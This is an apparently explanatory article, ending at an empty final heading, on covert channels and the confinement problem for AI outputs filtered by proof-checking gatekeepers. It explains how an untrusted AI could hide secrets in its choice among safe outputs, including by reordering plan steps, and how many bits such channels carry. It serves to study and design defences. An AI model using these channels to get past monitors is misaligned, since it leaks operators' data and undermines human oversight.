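# Covert channels and the confinement problem in verified AI output filtering

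## The confinement problem and the AI gatekeeper

The confinement problem is how to run an untrusted program on private data while preventing it from passing information to anyone but its caller. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, posed it in 1973. Ordinary access control, which restricts who may open which file, does not solve it, because the program must read the data to do its job and could then leak it.

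The same problem arises again in a family of proposals for making artificial intelligence safe. An AI system that nobody fully trusts produces an answer, a plan or a piece of control software, together with a mathematical proof that the result is safe. A small trusted program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof and releases the result only if the proof holds. Even if the gatekeeper makes no mistakes, the result may carry a hidden message, because the AI may have chosen one safe output over another for the information it conveys to someone. How far designers can limit such messages is an old question in computer security, and Lampson's three-page note already covers much of it.

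### A customer, a service and a bill

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) begins with a customer who wants to run a program owned by someone else, such as a tax calculator that charges for each use. The customer has to give this program, called the service, confidential data that its owner must not learn. But some information has to reach the owner, who needs a copy of the bill to collect payment.

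The service can harm its customer by failing to do what its owner advertised or by leaking the customer's data to the owner. Bad results leave evidence the customer can use to claim compensation, but a leak generally leaves none. The confinement problem concerns only leaks, and a solution does not have to keep every confined program working. It is acceptable for a program that tries to escape to get stuck, as long as it gets no data out.

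Three terms from information theory help measure how much information leaks. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a coin landed heads. A channel is anything that one party can influence and another can observe, such as a lamp in a window across the street. The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry, in bits per use or per second. A noiseless channel with N distinguishable states has a capacity of log₂ N bits per use, so a bill whose total can take any of 1,024 values carries at most 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Noise lowers the capacity but need not reduce it to zero. If a receiver misreads a one-bit signal 40 per cent of the time, at random, the capacity is still about 0.03 bits per use. The sender then needs at least about 34 uses per bit, and can make errors as rare as it likes with suitable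 coding.

### The leaks

Lampson lists six leaks, after a preliminary one numbered zero in which a service with its own memory collects data and gives them to its owner the next time the owner calls it. Some of the six are simple. The service can write the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory. It can create a temporary file, which no reasonable system would forbid, and give access to the owner, who checks at intervals and reads the data before the file disappears. It can also send a message to one of the owner's running programs through the system's messaging facility.

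A less obvious route is the bill, in which the service can encode data because the owner must get a copy. Lampson estimates that restricting the form of bills reduces this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits"; eliminating it takes more far-reaching measures. Thirty bits are enough to distinguish about a billion different bills. If the owner also pays for the computing resources, the owner can learn something from how much time the service uses. Lampson's remedy is to have the customer pay for those resources instead.

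The two subtlest examples, which Lampson credits to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, leak data without writing it to a file or sending it in a message. Some systems stop a program from writing to a file while another program is reading it. A service with only read permission can then signal by opening and closing a file, without changing its contents. A second program tries to open the same file and can infer the file's state from whether the attempt succeeds. Lampson's full scheme uses three files, one for the bit itself and two as clocks, so that the sender can signal that a bit is ready and the receiver can signal that it has arrived.

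In Fraser's other example, the service varies how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, or how often it requests new pages of memory. A program running on the same machine observes the system speed up or slow down. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but coding will get the data through as long as the effect on performance is not exactly zero, for the same reason that a signal misread 40 per cent of the time still has some capacity.

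### Lampson's rules

Lampson first requires that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. Such a program is confined if it also obeys the rule of *total isolation*, which forbids it to call any other program. A "call" here is any transfer of control that the program causes. Lampson thought this rule quite impractical because it forbids requests to the operating system, which can leak information even when they look innocent, as the file lock shows. It also forbids the implicit calls that come with paging and sharing the processor.

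*Transitivity* relaxes the rule by letting a confined program call another program that is either trusted or also confined. Every program depends on the supervisor, the core of the operating system, which nobody can confine. The customer therefore has to trust the supervisor not to leak data or help another program leak it. To make the supervisor trustworthy, its designers must list every possible channel and block each one. This requirement is the weak point of the argument, as Lampson acknowledged. He did not expect there to be a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and he offered his own list only as the full range of possibilities he had been able to think of.

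Lampson sorted the channels into three kinds. *Storage channels* use anything the supervisor keeps that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, either at the same time or later. All the leaks on the list belong here except the bill and the effect on the machine's speed. *Legitimate channels* are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. *Covert channels*, in his usage, are things not intended for information transfer, such as the load on the system.

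Fairly ordinary engineering can close storage channels once they are found. For the file lock, the supervisor can make a copy whenever another program tries to write to a file that a confined program is reading. The confined program continues reading the copy and the write proceeds, so the writer cannot tell that the file was being read.

Lampson pairs two rules for legitimate and covert channels. *Masking* means that the caller determines everything the confined program puts into these channels. Industrial purchase orders let customers write their own bills in this way: the vendor publishes its terms, the customer computes the amount from them, and the vendor can still refuse the job. *Enforcement* means that the supervisor makes the program's effect on covert channels match what the caller specified, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. This may reduce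 performance a great deal, and according to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner judged the loss unreasonable in a 1975 reply. Lampson also suggested a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit the capacity of the covert channels and leave them open.

Usage has since changed. Security engineers now call both storage channels and timing channels covert. A timing channel conveys information through when something happens. Hiding data in a legitimate output is called information hiding. Storage and timing channels can overlap. For example, the position of a disk's arm is a stored state, but another program learns it from the order in which its own requests come back. In the broad sense, a covert channel is any way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. This includes both a bill whose last digits encode a customer's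 data and a machine that slows down to send a signal.

### From programs to AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, brought the confinement problem to AI. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked how one might "leakproof" the singularity, the point at which machines far surpass human intelligence. In response, Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) defined an "AI confinement problem", reviewed existing solutions and their shortcomings, and proposed a protocol for a more secure confinement environment. He aimed only for a protocol that might delay harm while people got some benefit from the system. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he still thought long-term confinement was unlikely to succeed. He also gave a new example of Lampson's covert channel, an AI that could send Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

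Total isolation is no more practical here than it was in 1973. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defines a "contained machine" as one that leaks no classified information through its computation or its output. It also repeats Chalmers's point that if an AI runs wholly inside a simulated world, every fact about the real world counts as classified, so a perfectly contained machine can't help with any real problem. A useful machine therefore has to release some information, as the 1973 program did with its bill.

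Later writers have adopted Lampson's rules largely unchanged. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists masking and enforcement as minimum requirements for confining an AI, in nearly his words. *Guillotine* (2025) develops the idea into a design for a hypervisor, the layer of software that runs other systems in isolation from the hardware. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) replaces Lampson's fixed program with a learned agent that acts strategically.

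### How a gatekeeper works

Unlike a sealed box, the gatekeeper is meant to let useful outputs out. One detailed plan comes from Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. David "davidad" Dalrymple, the programme's first director, was dissatisfied with the usual ways of testing AI models. A test set is finite and expert attackers cannot try everything, so a clean result gives little confidence about prompts that nobody tried. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) wanted a guarantee covering an infinite family of starting conditions.

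AI systems and human experts first build a *world model*, a mathematical description of the part of the world in which the AI will act. For a power grid, the model would specify the grid's possible states and the rules by which one state leads to another. Teams of people audit the model, because every later guarantee holds only relative to it.

The layer above the model is the *safety specification*, a formal statement of which outputs or consequences are acceptable. Dalrymple's example is an upper limit on the probability that the AI's control injures someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. Such a specification needs a world model because it refers to events in the world.

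An AI then searches for a *proof certificate*, evidence that the system or its output meets the specification. A certificate is useful because checking it is much easier than finding it. For example, the factors 83 and 97 prove that 8,051 is not a prime number. Finding them takes a search, but checking them takes one multiplication. Certificates for a power grid are far larger, but they are still much easier to check than to find. Dalrymple also accepts weaker evidence when a full proof is out of reach, such as the record of a randomised calculation that becomes correct only as it runs longer.

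Finally, a *proof checker* reads the certificate and accepts or rejects it. A formal proof shows that the checker accepts only valid certificates, so it does not matter how an AI found the certificate. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity projects, treats this point as the foundation of the field.

A recent example gives an idea of what such a guarantee looks like. The checker in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reads purported proofs that a logical formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Its theorem runs

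accepted ⟹ there is a formula f such that parse(b) = f and f is unsatisfiable,

where b is the string of bytes that the checker received. The theorem thus covers reading the file as well as judging the proof. Even the last step needed care. In an earlier version, deliberately swapping two exit commands produced a checker that still passed verification and printed "verified" for every proof it had rejected. The repair was to make the printing function itself demand the soundness claim.

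Dalrymple uses "gatekeeper" both for an AI that understands the consequences of another AI's actions and for the workflow as a whole. People must trust only the checker, the world model and the specification, while the AI systems that search for proofs can remain untrusted. The wider family of such designs is called *guaranteed safe AI*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), with Dalrymple as first author, defines it by the same three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that supplies an auditable proof certificate.

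### One proof in advance, or a check on every output

In static certification, a gatekeeper examines a controller once, before deployment, and the proof covers every situation the world model allows. The controller then acts without further approval. In run-time verification, the deployed system contains a verifier fast enough to check decisions as they are made. This helps when covering all cases in advance would need exponentially growing computation. The two methods work well together because run-time checks on a certified controller can reveal that the real environment has drifted from the model. Dalrymple also wants a less capable backup policy with stronger guarantees to take over when verification of the main policy fails.

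For confinement, checking each output at run time and certifying a controller once differ less than they may seem to. Each output that a run-time gate releases is a new opportunity to signal. A certified controller passes the gate only once, but its proof guarantees just that all its actions will be safe. The proof doesn't determine which of several safe actions the controller will take after seeing particular data, so the controller could still signal through that choice.

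Moon and Varshney (2026) combine the two approaches in *Containment Verification*. They prove the gate correct in advance, and the gate then handles every action of an AI about which they assume nothing. If the gate rejects an action, the action has no external effect. The proof treats the AI as a procedure with an empty body that may return any value of the permitted type, so the result holds for every strategy the AI could follow, however capable it is. They did this for PocketFlow, a small framework through which language models call tools, and used the proof language Dafny to check the proof.

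The guarantee depends on a condition that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which requires every externally visible effect to pass through the interface they model. The guarantee doesn't cover bugs in the operating system or the hardware, and they recommend a conventional sandbox underneath. Effect exclusivity turns Lampson's demand that somebody list all the channels into an assumption of the theorem. In its call, ARIA similarly limits its claims to "pure cyber", meaning bits sent through wires, and leaves physical side channels to other defences. ARIA also concedes that a specification may be incomplete.

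### What became of the plan, and a variant with a ledger

ARIA has since changed course. Under the first thesis, a convincing technical demonstration was also meant to build political consensus that the most powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that he had stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised models for the workflow, because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. In May 2026 his successor, Nora Ammann, conceded in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and said the programme would work on society's resilience instead. The £18 million meant for training models went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as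 the first application. Eight projects now share £22 million, and containing AI agents is among their aims, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page.

The gatekeeper is no longer the programme's intended worldwide standard. The technical arrangement remains in Ammann's thesis, where AI does the difficult search and the checker stays small and trusted.

A closely related design attaches the proof to each answer. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) calls it proof-carrying output, after proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof about its own behaviour. A named authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can always decide. Signed inputs x and an AI's output y comply if φ(x, y) = 1. Independent validators check a proof of this before anyone acts on the output.

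Avni and colleagues add accountability to the gatekeeper. Before acting, the user commits the query, the specification, the output, the proof, the validator's version and the time to an append-only ledger. The commitment is cryptographic, so nobody can change the contents later, and the proof stays hidden until it is needed for an audit. The user therefore cannot later deny what the AI produced or which check it passed. Avni and colleagues built working versions for tax computation, autonomous vehicle conduct and recommendation transparency. They leave out free-form prose, and they treat the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the specification as separate problems.

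The ledger makes an output easier to investigate later if someone suspects it, but it does not make the output less informative to those who see it. How much φ constrains the output depends on the task. Where tax rules fix the exact amount owed, φ leaves the AI no choice of figure, much as Lampson's customer left the service no choice of bill. Traffic rules usually allow a vehicle more than one way to drive, so φ usually leaves the AI driving it some choice.

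### Lampson's roles in the new setting

| Lampson's note | AI behind a gatekeeper |
|---|---|
| Customer with private data | The operator who gives the AI a task and the data for it |
| Service | The AI |
| Owner of the service | Anyone who sees released outputs and knows how to read them, including another AI |
| Bill | The accepted output |
| Supervisor | The gatekeeper |

The correspondence is close enough to be useful but inexact in two ways, one of which concerns the supervisor. Lampson distinguished a service that fails to perform as advertised from one that leaks, and he saw no general technical remedy for failure to perform short of certifying the program. A proof certificate is that kind of remedy. It addresses the problem he set aside, and it covers leaks only to the extent that the safety specification mentions them, whereas his supervisor had to be trustworthy about every path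 out of the machine.

The bill is the other point where the analogy is loose. In 1973 the result of the computation went back to the customer, who was entitled to it, and the bill was a by-product that the customer could work out beforehand from published terms. An AI's accepted output is often both the result and the bill, and it goes where others can see it. If the operator could have computed that output in advance, there would have been little reason to ask the AI. Masking in Lampson's full sense is therefore unavailable for most tasks worth giving to an AI. The operator can settle the safety specification in advance, but a specification typically admits many outputs, whereas Lampson's customer arrived at a single figure. The AI chooses from the accepted set, which contains every output the gatekeeper would release in a given situation.

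## Why an output can pass a safety check and still leak

Suppose that in some situation the gatekeeper accepts exactly two outputs, A and B, and both are safe. The AI has read a secret bit, and it sends A if the bit is 0 and B if the bit is 1. Either output passes the check, but anyone who knows the rule can learn the bit from the output.

The checker has made no mistake, and a more careful one would do no better. An AI that uses no randomness can respond to the secret in only four ways:

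| Output if the secret is 0 | Output if the secret is 1 | What an observer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Nothing |
| B | B | Nothing |
| A | B | The secret |
| B | A | The secret |

Now suppose the secret is 0 and the output is A. Both the signalling AI and an AI that always sends A would produce this output. Even a gate with access to the secret could not distinguish the two AIs using this output alone, because they differ only in what they would have sent if the secret had been 1.

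Shmatikov's course slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, include a one-line program that leaks a secret in the same way. It sets a public variable to true if the secret is true and to false otherwise. No instruction copies the secret, yet the public variable ends up equal to it. Security researchers call this an implicit flow.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published what became the standard definition of "nothing leaks" in 1982. They considered a machine shared by users with high clearance, who may see secrets, and users with low clearance, who may not. The machine has the property of noninterference if deleting all the high users' commands would make no difference to what the low users see. For a deterministic machine,

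out(w) = out(purge(w)) for every sequence of commands w,

where out(w) is what the low users observe after the sequence w, and purge(w) is the same sequence without the high users' commands.

For an AI behind a gate, let x be everything the observer is allowed to know, s the secret and f(x, s) the released output. Noninterference then becomes

f(x, s) = f(x, s′) for all x, s and s′.

x has to be chosen carefully. A tax calculator's answer depends on the customer's income, so if the whole income counts as secret, the program fails this test even when it works correctly. Shmatikov gives the example of a password prompt, which has to reveal whether a guess was right. The usual remedy is declassification, deciding beforehand that the program may release a particular result computed from the secret. In the tax example, the amount owed becomes part of x, and under the definition the output may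 reveal nothing more.

Language models usually choose their words by sampling, so for them the definition has to require that each output have the same probability whatever the secret is. Requiring only that the same outputs remain possible is too weak. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, without specifying how it chooses. Both outputs are possible for either secret, so the system meets the weaker requirement. But if it chooses among the three options with equal probability, its output matches the secret two times out of three, which leaks about 0.08 bits.

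### A kernel that passed its proof

Jonathan Millen, who worked on secure operating systems at the research organisation MITRE, was shocked by the difference between checking single actions and checking for leaks. He had just proved that an experimental kernel for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, then a leading formal account of military secrecy. Under the model's two main rules, "no read up" and "no write down", a user may read only documents at or below their own clearance and write only to documents at or above it.

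In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a meeting with the development team in which Lee Schiller, the kernel's designer, explained how a high-level process could signal by using up the disk quota. A lower-level process could detect this, for instance when its own request for space failed. Neither process had broken a rule, because the high-level one wrote only high-level files and the low-level one read none of them, and Millen found this "profoundly disturbing".

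His proof was correct. The model's rules apply to each access separately, and each access was legal. Goguen and Meseguer's test would have exposed the leak, because deleting the high-level process's commands lets the low-level request for space succeed where it had failed before.

### What the theorems prove about filters

Later work showed that the problem with Millen's kernel is general and not the result of a badly chosen model. A *trace* is the complete record of one execution, and a *trace property* is a set P of acceptable traces. If T is the set of all traces a system can produce, the system satisfies the property when every trace in T is also in P, written T ⊆ P. "Never send a message after reading a file" is a trace property, and so is any specification that a gate can check one run at a time.

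A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, so a system that satisfies one still satisfies it when some of the system's traces are removed. McLean (1994) used this fact in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* to show that a broad class of confidentiality policies are not trace properties. He started with a system that can produce every possible trace. An observer learns nothing about the secret from this system, in the sense that any public behaviour could have occurred with any secret. If confidentiality were a trace property, its set would have to contain every trace, and every system would pass, including one that repeats each secret input as a public output one step later. McLean credited the underlying point to his colleague Jim Gray.

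The two-output example has the same structure. If either output can occur with either secret, there are four possible runs, and the gate accepts all of them. The signalling AI leaks the secret because it produces only two of them, A with 0 and B with 1.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyzes monitors that track a program step by step, record everything it has done and stop it if the next step would break the policy. These monitors have no information about what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that they can enforce only trace properties, and not even all of those. Absence of information flow is not a trace property, so no such monitor can enforce exactly that policy. Essentially the same limit applies if the monitor replaces a forbidden action with an acceptable one, much as Dalrymple's gatekeeper does when it hands control to a backup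 policy.

Remembering past outputs helps a monitor gather evidence, especially if it has the secret and a particular code to test for. Suppose twenty successive choices between A and B match a 20-bit secret. An honest AI that tossed a coin each time would produce that match about once in a million attempts, so the match is strong grounds for suspicion but not proof. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for monitors that see only messages. Even the exact distribution of messages for each task determines the total leakage only if, in every state of the task, either the permitted message or the remaining private data is fixed.

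Clarkson and Schneider coined the term *hyperproperty* for the kind of property that trace properties leave out. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, in effect a list of the systems that a policy allows. A system with trace set T satisfies the hyperproperty H if T ∈ H, so whether it complies can depend on how its runs compare with one another. All the information-flow policies they investigated were hyperproperties and not trace properties. They did not state this as a general theorem because there is no universally accepted definition of an information-flow policy.

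Their work also applies to the usual way of building verified software, which starts with a loose specification and narrows it until only a program is left. This narrowing, called refinement, never breaks a trace property but can break a hyperproperty. For example, the system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit can be refined into one that always outputs the secret bit. An AI behind a gatekeeper refines the safety specification in the same way, because the specification permits A or B and the AI selects which one to output.

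Some specification languages cannot express the requirement that outputs not leak secrets. Engineers often describe a system's behaviour over time in temporal logic, but the standard versions refer to only one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) presented HyperLTL, a logic that can refer to several runs at once, along with a prototype program for checking part of it. Such a logic can express the requirement that any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs. If a gatekeeper's language lacks this feature, the gatekeeper can still verify many safety properties, but its users cannot specify a check for leaks.

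These results rule out any method that judges each run separately and accepts every system that keeps the secret and no others. They don't imply that a filtered AI will leak, or that filters are useless against leaks. Schneider noted in a footnote that a monitor can enforce a stricter rule, which prevents information flow but also forbids some harmless behaviour.

### Accepting a single output

If a gate assumes nothing about the AI, such a rule must allow only one output for each public input x. If the gate accepted two outputs for some x, the signalling AI would pass. When it accepts only one for each x, everything it releases is a function of x, so checking each run separately is enough and the gate does not need to compare runs.

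The same reasoning applies to the guarantee in *Containment Verification*, which holds for every strategy the AI might follow, including signalling through its choice of permitted actions. If the policy permits more than one action, the AI can send a message this way while the proof that each action complies with the policy remains valid.

This remedy works for a large learned model as well as for a small program, since the gate never has to inspect the AI's internals. But most tasks have more than one good answer, so somebody must decide which one the gate accepts. The remedy also rejects AIs that would have done no harm, such as one that tosses a fair coin between A and B. And the AI can still submit something unacceptable, so an observer who can see refusals can get information from whether an output is accepted or refused.

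### Comparing pairs of runs

A designer who wants to allow several acceptable outputs can examine the AI itself before deployment. Schneider's limit does not apply to tools that analyse a program's text, because their analysis can include runs that never take place. Static certification, which approves a controller once, could therefore in principle check for leaks.

*Self-composition* turns the comparison of two runs into an ordinary check on one. For a program that reads a secret h and writes a public output l, the method makes a copy in which every variable has a new name, so that h becomes h′ and l becomes l′, and runs the original followed by the copy. An ordinary verification tool then tries to prove that if the public variables of the two agree at the start, they agree at the end, whatever the values of h and h′. For the signalling program, the tool will find the counterexample h =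 0 and h′ = 1, which ends with l = A and l′ = B. If the proof succeeds, the program's final public output does not depend on the secret.

Clarkson and Schneider generalised the technique. If k partial runs are always enough to show a violation of a policy, then checking the policy reduces to checking an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. Two copies are enough for the policy that a system must look deterministic to a public observer. Other policies need more. For example, if a secret is split into k shares that reveal it only when all are combined, checking that a system never outputs all k shares across its runs requires k copies. If k has no upper limit, no fixed number of copies is enough. The technique also fails for definitions that require some other run to exist, because no finite set of runs can prove that the required run doesn't exist.

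*Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* describes how engineers can check security policies in this way with tools already used to check the high-level designs of industrial systems. However, the combined system is much larger than the original. A system with a million states has a trillion pairs of states.

### The seL4 proof

A proof about the operating-system kernel seL4 shows roughly what such a comparison takes for real software. seL4 is a microkernel, a small core that controls memory and communication and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. In their 2013 paper *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented a machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. They assumed that all the programs running on the kernel were malicious and working together, which is also the right assumption for an untrusted AI.

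The kernel divides the machine into partitions, and a policy states which partition may send information to which. The proof compares pairs of kernel states, one step at a time. It assumes that the two states look the same to some partition p and to the scheduler, which decides which partition runs. If the running partition is allowed to send to p, the proof assumes that the states look the same to the running partition too. It then shows that they still look the same to p after one step. Because this holds for every step, it holds for whole runs.

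Trying to prove this condition uncovered channels, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. In seL4, a capability is a token that gives access to an object, and the kernel deletes an object only when the last capability for it disappears. A partition could therefore delete its own capability to find out whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of every such capability to be kept where no partition can reach it. They also barred partitions from receiving device interrupts, so programs have to check the devices themselves.

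Murray and colleagues also met the choice between A and B inside the kernel. The specification left some decisions open, and the C code made them using internal data, in ways that programs could observe. An implementation could have based these decisions on a secret, so each one counted as a potential channel in the proof. Murray and colleagues had to rewrite the specification until it left no observable decisions open, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. An earlier team had already spent 25 person-years proving that the code meets its specification.

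The theorem does not cover timing. A program can delay the next partition by making a request to the kernel just before its turn ends, and programs that share a cache, a small fast memory, can affect each other's speed. The proof also assumes that devices do not access memory directly, and it would miss a processor register that the kernel neither reads nor clears. *Time Protection* (2018) judged that the formal methods of the day could not provide a complete proof against timing channels for any non-trivial system. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection*, reported in September that verification of seL4's defences against timing channels was still under way.

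The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that seL4's confidentiality proof now covers 64-bit Arm processors. A recent release also fixed problems in code that the proofs do not cover, several of which Anthropic had reported. The proof's hardware model is known to omit some channels, and the Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute".

For a gatekeeper, the policy between partitions matters more than any of these omissions. If the policy allows partition 1 to send to partition 2, partition 1 may send anything. The theorem guarantees that information travels only along permitted connections, and an AI's accepted output is a permitted connection. A kernel like seL4 can close the other ways out of the machine, but the theorem does not cover what the AI writes in its output.

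### Applying this to a large model

A proof like seL4's would probably fail for the AI model itself, because the model does not satisfy exact noninterference. When a model reads a private record, the record usually shifts the probabilities of some words slightly, even without any intent to signal. Exact noninterference forbids that shift just as it forbids a deliberate code. Even if the property held, it would be hard to prove, because a large language model has billions of learned numbers and no specification of what each part is for.

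Testing pairs of runs is more practical. The operator replaces the private record with a different one, keeps the public input and the random numbers the same, and compares the outputs. Any difference shows that the output depends on the record, although that dependence may be innocent. Matching outputs are only weak evidence that nothing leaks, because a 30-bit secret has about a billion values to try for each public input, and a model could leak the secret on only a few of those inputs.

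*Secure multi-execution* requires no analysis of the model. The operator runs two copies. One receives the public input x and the secret s, and its output goes only to people who may see the secret. The other receives x and a fixed dummy value d in place of s, and only its output goes to the public. The public output is then f(x, d), which cannot depend on s, whatever function f the model computes. If the model samples its outputs, the random numbers it uses must also be independent of s. The guarantee comes from how the copies are connected, so it holds for a model of any size.

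This method depends on keeping the two copies separate. The public copy must not wait for the private one or share memory with it, and a kernel like seL4 can help enforce this. The model must also not have learned the secret in training or kept it from an earlier call, because then the dummy value would not hide it. The method protects only the customer's data, so the public copy can still choose between A and B to pass on something it learned in training, or something about itself, to another AI that reads the output.

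Running the model twice roughly doubles the computation, and more levels of secrecy need more copies. A more serious problem arises when a task's public result depends on private data. For example, an assistant that books a medical appointment must choose the right specialist for the patient, and a copy without access to the records can't do this reliably. The operator could let the private copy pass the name of a speciality across the boundary. But then a program with access to the secret is again choosing among acceptable outputs, and how much it can reveal depends on how many specialities it can choose from.

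## How many bits the accepted outputs can carry

If the booking assistant has 16 specialities to choose from, the name it passes across the boundary carries at most 4 bits, because 2⁴ = 16. Likewise, if a gatekeeper would accept M outputs that an observer can tell apart, one output carries at most log₂ M bits.

### Deriving the bound

Let S be the secret and Y the output that the observer sees. The entropy H(Y) is, roughly, the average number of bits it takes to identify Y. It is largest when all M outputs are equally likely, and then it equals log₂ M. H(Y | S) is the entropy that remains for someone who already knows the secret. The difference between the two is the mutual information, Claude Shannon's measure of how much Y reveals about S on average:

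I(S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | S) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ M.

The first inequality holds because entropy is never negative.

An AI can reach the limit of log₂ M bits by numbering the M accepted outputs and submitting the one whose number is its message. Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, states this as a theorem about AI agents that exchange messages through a verifier. If the agents can choose freely among M valid alternatives and decode each other's choices with almost no errors, they can communicate essentially log₂ M bits.

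The bound holds whether or not anyone can detect the message. If the AI first encrypts the message with a key it shares with the receiver, its choices may look random to everyone else, but they still carry at most log₂ M bits. An operator can therefore limit a leak without knowing the code, or even whether there is one.

M must count every output the gate could accept across all the values the secret might take. Suppose the gate accepts only A when a secret bit is 0 and only B when it is 1. Although the gate accepts only one output in each case, M is 2 for an observer who does not know the secret, and seeing the output reveals the bit. Anything else the observer can see, such as a refusal or when an output arrives, also adds to the number of distinguishable outcomes.

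### A plan with ten steps

Suppose an AI writes maintenance plans for a factory. Each plan has ten steps that can go in any order, a machine setting with 1,000 acceptable values, and one of four materially different strategies. The gate checks that the plan is safe, and every combination passes. The AI submits 100 plans a day.

| Choice left to the AI | Alternatives | Bits per plan | Bits per day |
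|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the steps | 10! = 3,628,800 | 21.8 | 2,179 |
| Setting | 1,000 | 10.0 | 997 |
| Strategy | 4 | 2.0 | 200 |
| All three | 14,515,200,000 | 33.8 | 3,376 |

Because the numbers of alternatives multiply, their bits add up to about 34 per plan and 3,400 per day, enough for about 420 characters of text at eight bits each. If some settings were safe only with certain strategies, M would be smaller than the product, but the product would still be a valid upper limit.

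Nearly two thirds of the capacity comes from the order of the steps, which makes no difference to the work. If the operator sorts the steps alphabetically and fixes the setting, only the choice of strategy remains, and the capacity falls to 2 bits per plan, or 200 bits per day.

Tailor similarly divides the capacity of an agent's message into the choice of tool names, the order of the metadata and the choice between courses of action. A standard format largely removes the first two but leaves the last. In trials with two small open-weight models, Tailor trained decoders to recover a hidden state from the agents' messages. The decoders beat the best blind guess by about 35 percentage points on planning tasks but by only 2 on summarisation. Tailor attributes the difference to the larger number of valid alternatives in planning.

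### Average leakage and the chance of a correct guess

Because mutual information is an average, a leak can be serious even when its mutual information is modest. Geoffrey Smith shows this in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) with two programs that each read a 64-bit secret number, with every value equally likely. One program outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1. The other always outputs the last nine bits of the secret.

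The second program leaks slightly more than the first by Shannon's measure, 9 bits against about 8.2, but the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight. An observer who sees the second program's output still has only one chance in 2⁵⁵, or about 36 quadrillion, of guessing the secret in one try.

Smith proposed measuring that chance directly. Before any output, the observer's best guess is the most likely secret, which succeeds with probability

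V(S) = maxₛ P(S = s).

After seeing the output, the observer guesses the secret that is most likely given that output. The average probability of success is then

V(S | Y) = Σᵧ maxₛ P(S = s, Y = y).

The *min-entropy leakage* is log₂(V(S | Y) / V(S)). It is about 61 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second, and these values reflect the danger much better.

This measure has the same upper bound as Shannon's. The sum for V(S | Y) has one term for each of the M outputs, and no term can exceed V(S), so V(S | Y) is at most M × V(S). An output that carries at most k bits therefore multiplies the chance of a correct first guess by at most 2ᵏ. This holds for any probability distribution over the secrets, even if the AI samples its outputs at random. Smith proved that if all secrets are equally likely, every deterministic program reaches this bound and leaks log₂ of the number of outputs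 it can produce.

Smith also noticed that this figure equals the program's Shannon capacity, but wondered whether the match was a coincidence, because it fails for programs that use randomness. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues set out the general relation in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014). The min-capacity, which is the largest min-entropy leakage over all distributions of the secret, is at least the Shannon capacity, and the two are equal for deterministic systems.

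The choice of measure therefore makes no difference to the limit for an operator who counts the accepted set. It matters when someone instead estimates how much an AI leaks from its behaviour. A program that gives away a whole 64-bit key one time in eight leaks 8 bits on average, so a low average doesn't rule out a substantial chance of losing the whole key.

Averaging over public inputs can mislead in the same way. *NIFuzz* (2025), which describes a tool for estimating leaks, includes a small program with four possible outputs. The program's capacity is 2 bits for the public input that allows the most distinctions, but its average mutual information is 0.5 bits. If an untrusted AI might wait for the most favourable task, the operator should use the largest M that any public input allows.

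Suppose the secret in the factory example is a random four-digit PIN. If all the plan's choices are free, a single plan can reveal the whole PIN, because there are far more acceptable plans than PINs. If only the strategy is free, a single plan raises the chance of guessing the PIN on the first try from 1 in 10,000 to at most 4 in 10,000.

Alvim and colleagues recall an earlier theorem showing that min-capacity also limits the factor by which an observer's expected gain can grow when guessing part of the secret, or when guessing it within several tries. They prove a related limit for facts that the AI never read but that correlate with what it did read. The number of bits does not by itself measure the harm, because a chance that rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ has grown by a large factor but is still negligible.

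### Adding up a day's outputs

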